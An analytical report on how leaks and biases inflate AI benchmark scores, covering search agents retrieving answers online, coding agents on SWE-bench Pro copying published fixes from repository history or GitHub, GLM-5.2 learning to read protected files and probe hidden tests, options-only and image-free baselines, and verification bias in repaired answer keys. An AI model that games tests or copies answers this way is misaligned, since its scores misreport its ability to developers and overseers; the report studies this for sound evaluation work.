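Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on the HLE questions. This figure matches the gap between the agent's overall HLE score (24.8%) and its score on the questions for which it saw no suspicious link (20.8%). But the agent retrieved only three answers on this benchmark, so copying can have added at most 2 points. The rest would have to come from links that didn't reveal the answer, from chance, or from a difference in difficulty between the questions with and without suspicious links. With 149 questions, chance alone could easily produce a gap of this size.

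The study's results also cast doubt on its assumption that questions with and without leaks are equally hard. On MedQA, the agent scored 88% on the questions with a suspicious link and 93% on the rest. On MedMCQA, it scored 86% and 90%. The agent probably searches longer when a question is hard, and a longer search turns up more links of every kind. This seems more likely than links to quiz sites making the agent less accurate.

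Han and colleagues found direct evidence of the problem on GPQA. When they blocked Hugging Face, Perplexity's deep research agent did worse on the questions for which the agents had found a copy. The copies had apparently helped it with questions that were harder than average, which would explain why, before the block, the agents were no more accurate on those questions than on the others.

The inflation depends on the number of leaks and on how accurate the agent would have been on the leaked questions without the leak. For MedMCQA, which had 507 leaked questions, the inflation is 2.5 points if that accuracy equals the agent's accuracy on the other questions with search on (85%), and 5.4 points if it equals the agent's average with search off (72%). If the leaked questions are hard and the agent would have got only half of them right, the inflation is 11 points, so 4% is not a safe upper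 limit.

The agent also answered those 507 questions with search off. Knowing its accuracy on them would narrow the range, but for that run Wang and colleagues report only the average over each whole benchmark. An even better test would block only the leaked pages and rerun the same questions.

Anthropic did this on a small scale. In February it published the *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its test results, and over the following month it corrected several scores. A better method for detecting cheating had flagged solutions that the first method missed. Most of them were on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. The benchmark is meant to test searching, so only pages that give away the solution count as leaks.

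The new method flagged 11 problems in the version where several copies of the model work together. Anthropic added the leaking pages to its list of blocked sites and reran the 11 problems. The model still solved 8 of them, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score by almost 0.9 points, nearly four times as much.

It did take that shortcut for the single-agent version, where it marked three flagged solutions as wrong and lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Three more flagged solutions reduced the model's HLE score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. All these corrections cover only the cases the first method missed, so they don't show how much the leaks would have raised the scores if nobody had looked for them.

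### Why the same benchmark can leak in one run and not in another

Agents differ widely in how often they find the answers. Google's agent found the answers to 60 of 100 MedQA questions, while a Chinese agent, Step Deep Research, found the answers to only 9 of the same questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that Step's search engine favors Chinese pages and so finds fewer copies of English exams. A third agent, Valyu, found none, probably because it draws on selected sources such as PubMed.

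They then gave Valyu 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed articles. This time it retrieved the answer for 65 of them (the main text of the paper puts the rate at 78%). Restricting an agent to reputable sources keeps out quiz sites, but it doesn't help if the test questions come from those same sources. Programs that rely on the HPO have much the same problem.

*Agent2World* (2025) describes a system that writes programs specifying how a simulated environment behaves, and the system includes an agent that searches the web. To check for leaks, the paper compared everything this agent retrieved for 50 tasks with the reference programs and found no shared sequence of ten words. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the check could miss a copy with renamed variables, and even if 3% of tasks leaked, a sample of 50 would contain no leak about a fifth of the time.

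*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that this kind of contamination is a property of a particular run, not of the benchmark. The people who release a benchmark can check whether its questions appear in known training data, but they can't guarantee that no agent will ever find the answers online. A private test set stops being safe once someone posts it, and a benchmark newer than the model gives no protection because the agent searches the current web. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators record, next to each score, what the model could access during that run and whether anyone read the logs. It doesn't accept telling the model not to look for the answers as a safeguard, because that works only if the model obeys.

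## Do software agents solve the task or find the published fix?

A software agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and often browse the web. The best-known tests of these agents use bugs that programmers have already fixed in public, so an agent can pass by finding the published fix instead of working out the repair itself.

### How a repaired bug becomes a test item

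Open-source programmers usually keep a project in a repository, which stores the current files and a record of every saved change, or commit. Someone who finds a bug reports it in an issue. A programmer then proposes a fix in a pull request, and if the maintainers accept it, they merge it into the project.

SWE-bench, the original benchmark of this kind, has 2,294 such issues from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 of them. According to the research group Epoch AI, its items come from merged pull requests that also changed the project's tests. The agent receives the repository as it was before the merge, along with the issue's title and description. It edits the code, and the tests determine whether it has fixed the bug.

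*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to SWE-bench, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Scale Labs, part of the company that built it, says the builders look for pairs of consecutive commits where new tests fail before the change and pass after it. Experts then write a problem statement and a list of requirements with enough detail to reproduce the original fix.

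These experts write the question after seeing the answer, as happens with many medical test cases. Some leakage is unavoidable, because the tests may call a new function by the name it has in the original fix, and an agent can't guess that name. But a long list of functions also gives the agent part of the design. The problem statements average more than 4,500 characters, according to *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), a talk about a rival benchmark with prompts about half as long.

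### Four places where the fix can reach the agent

The issue may contain the fix, because people who report a bug sometimes suggest how to repair it. In 2024, researchers manually compared the real patches with the successful ones from SWE-agent running GPT-4, which then led the SWE-bench leaderboard. For 32.67% of those successes, the solution was in the issue or its comments.

This figure shows how many of the successes were exposed to a leak, not how much the leak inflated the score. The comments aren't part of the standard input that Epoch AI describes, so the agent may never have seen a solution that appeared only in the comments. Suggested fixes are also fair input if the agent only has to be useful and real bug reports contain them just as often.

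The agent can also find the fix in the repository's history. Benchmark builders roll a project's files back to an earlier commit to recreate it as it was before the repair. This changes the files the agent sees first but doesn't delete the later commits, so the agent can list them with one command and copy the repair with another.

Researchers at Meta reported this problem in SWE-bench in 2025. The benchmark's maintainers fixed it and said that it had affected only a tiny fraction of runs. That claim was hard to verify because it rested on a quick preliminary search, and nobody had an automatic way to check the older runs. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, partly because of training contamination. Three months later, ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole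 to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reported that the SWE-bench Pro environments also contained the full history, including the fix.

Agents with web access can skip the history and open the merged pull request or the repaired file on GitHub, the site that hosts most of these projects. They may also find the benchmark itself. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 study by Jain from the code-editor company Cursor, mentions an agent that found a copy of a SWE-bench task online with the hidden tests and the reference solution.

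The fourth place is the software installed on the test machine. One task in SWE-bench Multilingual, a version covering other programming languages, uses a bug reported in 2019 in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the machine's copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the repair, so the bug didn't occur. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed it and started looking for the fix. The newer copy revealed only that a fix existed, but in a language like Python, where packages usually come as readable source code, an agent could read the repair itself in a newer copy.

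### What Cursor found in 731 runs

To measure how often a current agent uses these routes, Jain examined 731 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, which has the same number of public tasks. The model ran at its "max" setting, which lets it work longest on each problem. A second AI agent read the problem statement and everything the first had done, then judged whether it had retrieved the known fix. This auditor was not shown whether the run had passed, which prevents the review bias of looking harder for cheating in successful runs.

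It concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. In 57% of all runs, the model found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the repository's history for the later commit.

Jain then retested the models in a sealed environment, which replaced the repository's history with a single commit and blocked the internet except for an approved list of sites for installing software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If everything the seal blocked counts as a leak, leaks had inflated the original score by 14.1 percentage points. The score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

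Opus 4.8 failed about 94 of the 731 tasks in the open environment and about 197 in the sealed one, so more than half of its failures did not show up in the open score.

### Why most of the retrieved successes survived

The 63% and the 14.1 points measure different things. Successes with a retrieved fix contributed

0.871 × 0.63 = 0.549, or about 55 points of the score.

Sealing the environment lowered Opus 4.8's score by 14.1 points. If the whole loss came from tasks for which it had retrieved the fix, it lost 26% of those 55 points and could still solve about three quarters of these tasks. Subtracting every retrieved success from the original score would have left 32%, less than half of what the model scored in the sealed environment.

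The three quarters is an estimate because the sealed run was a fresh attempt at every task, and results can change in either direction. If the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1%, we can calculate a lower limit.

| Result in the open environment | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed after retrieving the fix | 401 |
| Passed without retrieving it | 236 |
| Failed | 94 |
| Total | 731 |

In the sealed environment, the model passed about 534 tasks. At most 330 of these could be tasks that it had solved without retrieving the fix (236) or had failed (94). At least 204 or so must therefore come from the 401 tasks for which it had retrieved the fix, so it still passed at least half of those. The true share is probably much higher, since the model is unlikely to have passed every task it failed before.

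Some of the lost 14.1 points may also come from correct repairs that the tests rejected, which would make the sealed score too low. Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, audited SWE-bench Pro's tests and reported 25% false negatives, which are solutions that the tests failed but the auditors considered correct. Shi explains that tests taken from the original pull request can require its private helper functions, even though the task could be solved without them. An agent that copies the original fix will include those functions, but one that writes its own working fix may fail. The 25% may overstate the problem, because it measures how often the tests disagreed with a review that relied partly on a language model.

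### How the gap differs between models

Jain published the most detailed comparison for SWE-bench Multilingual. The table shows the models at their highest effort settings.

| Model | Open environment | Sealed environment | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 82% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 80% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 76% | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79% | 72% | 7.5 |
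| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 75% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 74% | 3.4 |

Opus 4.6 also lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro. The GPT models' drops on Multilingual ranged from 1.1 to 3.8 points across all effort settings, and Jain notes that they don't grow in the same way from older to newer models. The drops still aren't negligible, and GPT-5.4's is close to Opus 4.7's.

The leak changed the ranking. Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 by about 3 points in the open environment but trailed it by more than 4 in the sealed one. GPT-5.4 also fell behind Opus 4.6, though by less than a point, a gap that could be due to chance.

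Open access also exaggerated progress between models. Going from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 raised the open score by 14.8 points but the sealed score by only 6.0, so about 60% of the apparent improvement disappeared when the agent could no longer reach the history or the web. Open access also inflated the benefit of more effort, though by less. Raising Opus 4.8 from its lowest to its highest effort setting added 11.7 points in the open environment and 7.7 in the sealed one, so about a third of the gain depended on open access.

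Much of the recent progress on these benchmarks is still real. According to OpenAI, the best score on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if the later score were inflated by as much as Opus 4.8's and the earlier one not at all, 43 of the 57 points gained would remain.

Training may explain why some models search for the fix persistently. Developers often train coding models by rewarding them when their code passes tests, which also rewards any shortcut that makes the tests pass. The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) describes how Z.ai's model GLM-5.2 learned during such training to read protected files and probe hidden tests. Z.ai added filters and a second model to detect this behavior, but the behavior persisted when GLM-5.2 was run in SWE-bench Pro's original environment.

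### Datacurve found more copying by an older model

Datacurve looked for the same behavior before Jain did, but only in the repository's history. Shi reports that Opus 4.6 tried to recover the fix from the history in 25% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 18%. The Gemini models averaged about 1%, and the team found no cases among the GPT models. These figures are for attempts, and they combine Datacurve's own trials with runs on SWE-bench Pro. Shi doesn't give the number of runs. According to ProPakistani, the two Claude models passed by copying the fix in a lower share of the reviewed SWE-bench Pro runs, but still more than 12%.

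GPT models may still have looked up fixes even though they aren't on this list, because Datacurve's figures leave out the web route. In Jain's audit of Opus 4.8, that route was about six times as common as the history route.

The results for Opus 4.6 are harder to reconcile. If it copied the fix in 12% of its runs and could have solved three quarters of those tasks anyway, sealing the environment should have lowered its score by about 3 points. Jain found a drop of less than one point. Perhaps Opus 4.6 copied mostly easy repairs, or perhaps it searched the history less under Cursor's instructions. Chance could also explain part of the difference, because a score on 731 tasks can easily change by a point or two between runs. An audit of Opus 4.6's runs at Cursor would help to decide between these explanations, but Jain reports one only for Opus 4.8.

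A third group's scores also suggest that Opus 4.6 gained little from access to published fixes. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, hid the repository's history, blocked GitHub and ran several models on SWE-bench Pro. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. These restrictions can't explain a higher score, so other differences between the two setups must have mattered more.

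CAIS measured the effect of one of those differences on GPT-5.4, which scored 54.7% with OpenAI's own coding program and 50.5% with only a plain command line. Both scores are below the 57.7% OpenAI had reported. The choice of program alone moved the score by about 4 points, as much as the seal did for any GPT model in Jain's study. Subtracting one group's sealed score from another group's open score therefore doesn't measure inflation. Jain's comparison is more informative because the same group ran both versions.

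### What the sealed score leaves uncertain

Jain's seal also blocks legitimate help, such as online documentation, forums and the project's past changes, so the leak may not account for the whole drop of 14.1 points. A better test would keep the documentation and older commits and remove only what came after the bug report. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it removes only the later commits, as its *SWE-bench Verified* explains, but it also blocks the network entirely.

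Opus 4.6's score barely dropped under the same restrictions, so losing legitimate help doesn't seem to make the tasks much harder. This is only a rough check, because newer models may be better at using documentation and so lose more without it.

The restrictions on what an agent can access could also be incomplete. An agent that can install packages might be able to download a later release of the project that already contains the fix. Jain describes the network control as "best-effort", and CAIS warns that stronger models may find ways around its own restrictions.

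Sealing the environment also does not remove what a model remembers from training. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave two older Claude models only the text of an issue, without any code or file names, and asked which files the fix had changed. The models listed all of the right files for 63% to 65% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 12% in a similar collection of bugs from other Python projects. Part of this gap could arise if the fixes in SWE-bench Verified touch fewer files. When the models had to name only one correct file, the gap was smaller, at about 72% against 44%. Still, these results make memory a likely reason for some successes on that benchmark. Opus 4.8's 73.0% on SWE-bench Pro may therefore still overestimate how well it would do on new bugs.

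Jain also found that agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping, so the 63% figure applies to one model under one set of prompts. Cursor used repository environments that predated SWE-bench's clean-up of later commits. With newer environments, the 9% figure for searching the history might be lower, although some of those agents might have searched the web instead.

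The 63% also depends on the auditor, and Jain doesn't report how often people agreed with its verdicts. It can be hard to tell retrieval from reasoning when an agent opens the published fix after working out most of the repair. The drop in the score is the stronger finding because it doesn't depend on the auditor.

Both companies have commercial reasons to criticize SWE-bench Pro. Cursor sells a model that competes with Opus 4.8, and it prefers its own benchmark, which uses private code. Datacurve sells training data for coding models and promotes DeepSWE, whose 113 new tasks have no published fixes. But the largest drop Jain reports on SWE-bench Pro is for Cursor's own model, a result that a company trying to make its competitors look bad would have had little reason to publish.

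A faulty test environment can also affect a safety rating. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error had given the model more internal access at the start than intended. Anyone who cites the result in support of the model's "Critical" cyber rating should therefore treat it as an attack by someone who already had a foothold in the network.

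## Can models answer correctly without the question or the image?

The software agents that copied a published fix had found the whole answer, but a test item can also contain cues that only make the right answer easier to guess. In a multiple-choice question, the right option may be longer or more carefully worded than the wrong ones, called distractors, or some distractors may be obviously wrong. In a test of image reading, the text alone may be enough to answer the question. Such a cue is a leak if the score is supposed to show that the model knows the subject or can read the image.

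The position of the correct answer can also give it away. In some benchmarks, a model must find the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that in one such collection, replaying the run could confirm a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures. Where decisive steps are rare, the labeled step is almost always the last one, where the agent gave up, so a program that reads nothing and always picks the last step is almost always right.

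### How a hidden question can still be answered

To look for cues, researchers measure a partial-input baseline, which is the score a model gets when they withhold the part of the item it should need. Here are the options of an invented item:

- (A) Paint it green
- (B) Burn it with a match
- (C) Grip it close to the skin with fine tweezers and pull steadily upward
- (D) Wait for it to leave

The hidden question is "What should you do if you find a tick on your leg?" Someone with no idea what the question was can discard A, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three. They might also pick C because it is the longest and most precise. Someone who knows about ticks can do better by working out the question and then answering it.

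Now take 1,000 items with four options each. Blind guessing gets about 250 right. Suppose that 400 items have one silly option, which the model discards, and that in another 200 the longest option is right 60% of the time:

400 × 1/3 + 200 × 0.60 + 400 × 1/4 = 133 + 120 + 100 = 353.

The model scores 35% without seeing the questions, although no cue identifies any answer with certainty. Chance alone would give 25%, so only the other 10 points are evidence of cues.

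The best-known early tests come from natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) hid the first sentence of each pair. Their model still labeled 69.0% of the items correctly in SNLI, a widely used dataset, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It beat that baseline on six of ten datasets.

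### Do models remember the options?

In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 openly available language models the answer options but not the questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. Most scored well above chance. Qwen2-72B got 48.8% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. InternLM-2.5-7B got 74.9% on HellaSwag, which asks how a short description continues, compared with 89.2% when it was given the whole item.

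Shuffling the options made almost no difference, so the models weren't relying on the position of the options. Cao and colleagues then kept the right option and replaced the other three with wrong options from other questions. Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%, so more than half of its advantage over guessing depended on the original set of four options. The drop made them suspect training contamination, since a model trained on the item might recognize the set.

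Cao and colleagues tested whether contamination explains the high options-only scores by training LLaMA-2-7B on the questions from 15 MMLU subjects. Its options-only score rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects, but only from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others. On three benchmarks, the score also rose with the number of test questions in the training data, with a correlation above 0.9. They conclude that contamination is the main cause of the high scores.

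The experiment shows that contamination can produce such scores. It is weaker evidence about the original 17 models, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what they were trained on. Replacing the distractors also removes clues to the question, not just a set of options the model may have memorized. The question is harder to work out when option C no longer appears with three other things one might do to a tick. The 9-point rise on the 15 other subjects suggests that the model also learned something general, such as the habits of exam writers.

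All 17 were base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and the newest were from 2024. Cao and colleagues left out chat models because they may refuse to answer when there is no question.

### When guessing takes real knowledge

Newer models can explain their guesses. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of the models' reasoning was shallow. One question, hidden from the models, was which object could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, but because it was the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a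 gas stove, Gemini got the item wrong.

More often, the models used knowledge that the test was meant to measure. Many tried to infer the missing question, and on ARC their guess matched the real question in 83% of the cases they got right and 9% of those they got wrong. The models' written explanations passed several standard checks, but may still differ from how the models reached their answers.

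BenchMarker (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for auditing multiple-choice tests, builds on this distinction. It shows three strong models only the answer options and has them choose an answer and guess the question. It reports a shortcut only if the models choose the right option but guess a question different from the real one.

In an audit of 12 benchmarks, the models chose the right option for 83% of the items in TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, but only 6% counted as having a shortcut. The highest shortcut rate was 23%, for SocialIQA, a test of social common sense. These rates are approximate, because the language model that compares the questions matched human reviewers' judgments on about 82% of items, and always answering "no shortcut" would have matched them on 64%.

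The method can also miss shortcuts. A model that has memorized an item can reconstruct its question perfectly, and BenchMarker will then report no shortcut. The audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so memorization may account for part of the fall from 83% to 6%.

HellaSwag was the worst affected benchmark in Cao and colleagues' study, yet the audit found none of its items online. The models may still have trained on its files, since a web search can miss them. But a program wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, which might make them easy to spot even for a model that never saw the files.

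Shortcuts hardly affected the scores in the audit. When Balepur and colleagues left out the items with shortcuts, GPT-5's average went from 87.8% to 87.7%, and the ranking of ten models stayed the same. Badly written items mattered more. The models averaged 75% on items that broke at least two of 19 rules for writing exam questions and 83% on the rest. Leaving out the flawed items moved some models by two places in the ranking. The flawed items may also have been harder for other reasons.

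### Repairs that introduced new flaws

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, for which a language model wrote extra distractors. The average score of ten models fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro, as its builders intended, but not only because the questions became harder. BenchMarker found that the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one item asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", so a model that picks the new distractor "does not change" is marked wrong even though it is correct.

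In GoldenSwag, a repaired version of HellaSwag, the share of items with several right answers fell from 18% to 4%, and the share with options of uneven length fell from 52% to 43%. But the share with a grammatical mismatch between question and options rose from 68% to 79%. The automatic filter that removed bad items may have caused this rise without adding any errors, if mismatches were less common among the items it removed than among those it kept.

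### Image tests without the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran leading models on image benchmarks without the images. The table shows each model's accuracy without the images, then with them.

| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% / 61.5% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) | 20% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 37.9% / 77.8% |
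| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9% / 76.0% | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

Asadi and colleagues conclude that models keep 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images, on average across six benchmarks. This ratio includes answers that are correct by chance. GPT-5.1 kept 63% of its accuracy on MMMU-Pro, but only 45% (22.9 of 51.0 points) after subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, random guessing would score about 50%, which is two thirds of the accuracy of a model that scores 75%.

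They also trained a small language model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions, without any images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading image models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the text of ReXVQA contains many cues to the answers. It doesn't show that the other models used those cues, because they weren't trained on half a million of its questions, as the small model was.

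The wording of the prompt also affects the baseline. GPT-5.1 did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the researchers left the image out without saying so. When models aren't told, they often describe an image that doesn't exist and answer as if they had seen it. A baseline that asks models to guess may therefore miss some of the cues.

Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This removed about three quarters of each benchmark in the table. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, so the method would delete about half of a test in which every image was essential. It also keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on what remained of MicroVQA, which is worse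 than guessing. Cao and colleagues pruned their benchmarks in a similar way with 17 models, and one benchmark had too few questions left for them to report a score.

How much the image matters depends on the exam. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, tested 20 models on 2,579 questions with images from Japanese licensing exams, with and without the images. For the commercial models, the images added 5.7 points on the exam for physicians and 39.8 on the one for public health nurses. The physicians' questions often describe the patient in enough detail to suggest the diagnosis. The nurses' questions mostly use charts and tables, and the text explains what to look up without giving the values. (The nurses' result is less certain, because the reported percentages suggest that this exam had only 36 questions with images.)

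### Did the model use the cue?

If a model scores well without the question or the image, some items can be answered without it. The model may still use both when it sees the whole item. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that look for errors in agents' logs, and tests whether they rely on a cue by moving the cue while leaving the error in place. If the answer changes, the system was using the cue.

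Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, ran a similar test on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A language model that received only the questions scored 55.3%, more than two of the five models that also received the X-rays, but always answering "no" would have scored 52.0%, which also beats those two models. On 452 questions whose correct answer was always "yes", the text-only model scored 91.8% because it answered "yes" to almost everything.

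The researchers then kept each question and swapped in another patient's X-ray for which the opposite answer was correct. One model, LLaVA-Med-7B, said "yes" regardless of the image. Three others changed only 48% to 54% of the answers they had got right. They may have kept the rest because they relied on the text or because they misread the new X-ray. Even a simple classifier that saw only the X-rays changed just 59.5% of its correct answers.

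A test can contain cues even if models score poorly when given only part of the input, because some cues work only in combination. Suppose the right option always repeats an unusual word from the question. A model given only the options can't identify which word is repeated, and a model given only the question has no options to choose from. A model given both can answer every item correctly by matching the repeated word, without understanding any of the items.

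*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) found weaker cues of this kind in SNLI. A model given only the second sentence got 70.1% of the labels right. With the last noun of the first sentence added, it got 74.6%, solving 15% of the items that had seemed to require real understanding. For example, it learned that "camera" in the first sentence makes "The young boy is crying" a likely contradiction, apparently because children in the training examples smile at cameras.

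Filtering a benchmark with such baselines can therefore fail when a stronger model takes the test. SWAG, a test of common sense, uses wrong answers selected because they fooled a group of simple classifiers, some of which were given only part of each item. BERT, a stronger model that was given the whole item, then solved the test easily.

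## Do the choice of cases and the choice of labels to check also distort scores?

A score can be misleading even when no answer leaks. Answer keys contain mistakes, and evaluators who look for them rarely have time to check every item. If the model's results influence which labels they check, the corrected score has verification bias. Evaluators also choose the test items, and if these differ from the cases the model will handle in use, the score has spectrum bias.

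### When only some patients get the definitive test

Verification bias comes in two forms. In partial verification, the index test influences which patients get the reference standard, and some never do. In differential verification, every patient gets a reference standard, but the index test influences which one.

Heart scans show how partial verification works. A scan called SPECT can suggest that a patient's coronary arteries are narrowed, but the reference standard is angiography, in which doctors thread a tube into the arteries and take X-rays. Few doctors would do that to someone whose scan looks normal. Suppose that 1,000 patients have the scan and 235 of them go on to angiography:

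| Scan | Patients | Had angiography | Of those, diseased | Of those, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 300 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Normal | 700 | 35 | 7 | 28 |

Among the patients with a definite answer, the scan's sensitivity is 96% (160/167) and its specificity is 41% (28/68). The sensitivity looks so high because very few of the patients with a negative scan were checked for disease.

In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction that takes the share of diseased patients among those checked, separately for each scan result, and applies it to everyone with that result. Here 80% of the checked patients with abnormal scans had the disease, so an estimated 240 of all 300 patients with abnormal scans had it. The share was 20% for normal scans, which adds an estimated 140 diseased patients out of 700. The corrected sensitivity is 240/380, or 63%, and the corrected specificity is 560/620,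 or 90%.

Corrections in practice can be just as large. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study of SPECT in which the formula lowered sensitivity from 98% to 65% and raised specificity from 13% to 67%.

The formula assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had angiography were as likely to be ill as those who didn't. That is doubtful for normal scans, because a doctor who orders angiography anyway usually has another reason to worry. If only 10% of the unchecked patients with normal scans were ill, the sensitivity in the example would be about 77%, and the formula would have overcorrected.

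Two large reviews found almost no effect of partial verification on the diagnostic odds ratio, but that ratio is a poor measure for detecting the distortion. In the example, the ratio is 16 both before and after the correction because the correction lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, and the two changes cancel out.

Differential verification did show an effect. According to Pavlou and colleagues, in one of the reviews the odds ratio was 2.2 times as high in studies with this flaw (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.3), and in the other it was 1.6 times as high (0.9 to 2.9). They give the example of a lung scan for blood clots. Of 131 patients with a normal or nearly normal scan, 57 had angiography, and doctors followed the other 74 for a year to see whether a clot caused trouble. The scan was right for 91% of the patients who had angiography, and for 96% of all 131 if the other 74 count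 as free of clots. Some of those 74 may have had a small clot that went away by itself, so the true figure is probably in between.

### Checking only the answers a model got "wrong"

AI evaluators often do something similar when they repair an answer key. Suppose a model agrees with the key on 800 of 1,000 items. The developer asks experts to review the 200 disagreements, and they conclude that the model was right and the key wrong on 60. The developer corrects those 60 labels, and the score rises from 80% to 86%.

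Nobody has looked at the 800 agreements. If 5% of those labels are wrong too, the model made the same mistake as the key on 40 items and got credit for it. The true score is then

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82, or 82%.

The key's mistakes had lowered the model's score by 2 points overall, but reviewing only the disagreements raised it by 6. Such a review can raise the score but not lower it, however careful the experts are.

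The developer can correct for this by also having experts check a random sample of the agreements. If they review 100 of the 800 and find 5 wrong labels, the developer can estimate that about 40 of the 800 are wrong, which gives a score of 82%. This is the same calculation as Begg and Greenes's, but it is more reliable because random selection ensures that the checked items don't differ systematically from the unchecked ones. With only 100 items checked, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, which puts the score between 77% and 85%. A sample of 400 would narrow this to roughly 80% to 84%.

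A key repaired in this one-sided way is also unfair to other models. It now contains 60 corrections that the first model is certain to get right. A competitor may have been right on 60 other items where the key was wrong, but nobody reviewed those items if the first model agreed with the key.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft avoided this mistake in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) when they tested the grader for SDBench, their benchmark of simulated diagnosis. The grader is a language model that decides whether each diagnosis matches the published one. Physicians graded all 56 diagnoses that the best AI system gave on a held-out set of cases, whether or not the grader had accepted them, as well as 56 diagnoses by human doctors. They disagreed with the grader on five of the 112, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. This suggests that the grader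 didn't raise the scores much, though 112 diagnoses are too few to rule out an error of a few points.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro use software tests as their answer key. A test can reject a correct repair, which makes the score too low, or accept a faulty one, which makes it too high. An auditor who checks only failed attempts will mostly find the first kind of error.

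For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks, out of 500, that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. In another 26, the tests checked for things the task description didn't mention. One of those tasks came from a pull request that fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and its tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.

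The 59.4% rate applies only to the audited tasks, not to all of SWE-bench Verified. Those tasks were selected because o3, a strong model, had trouble with them, and an unfair test can cause such trouble. The audit supports a minimum of 82 faulty tasks in 500, or 16.4%. The other 362 tasks probably contain few unfair tests, since o3 passed them consistently, but they could contain many weak ones, because a test that accepts bad code makes a task easy to pass.

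The 2024 study that found the solution in the issue or its comments for about a third of SWE-agent's successes has the opposite limitation. It can help show how far a score may be too high, but it can't identify correct repairs that were counted as failures. The two results can't be combined into a corrected score because they come from different models and different versions of the benchmark.

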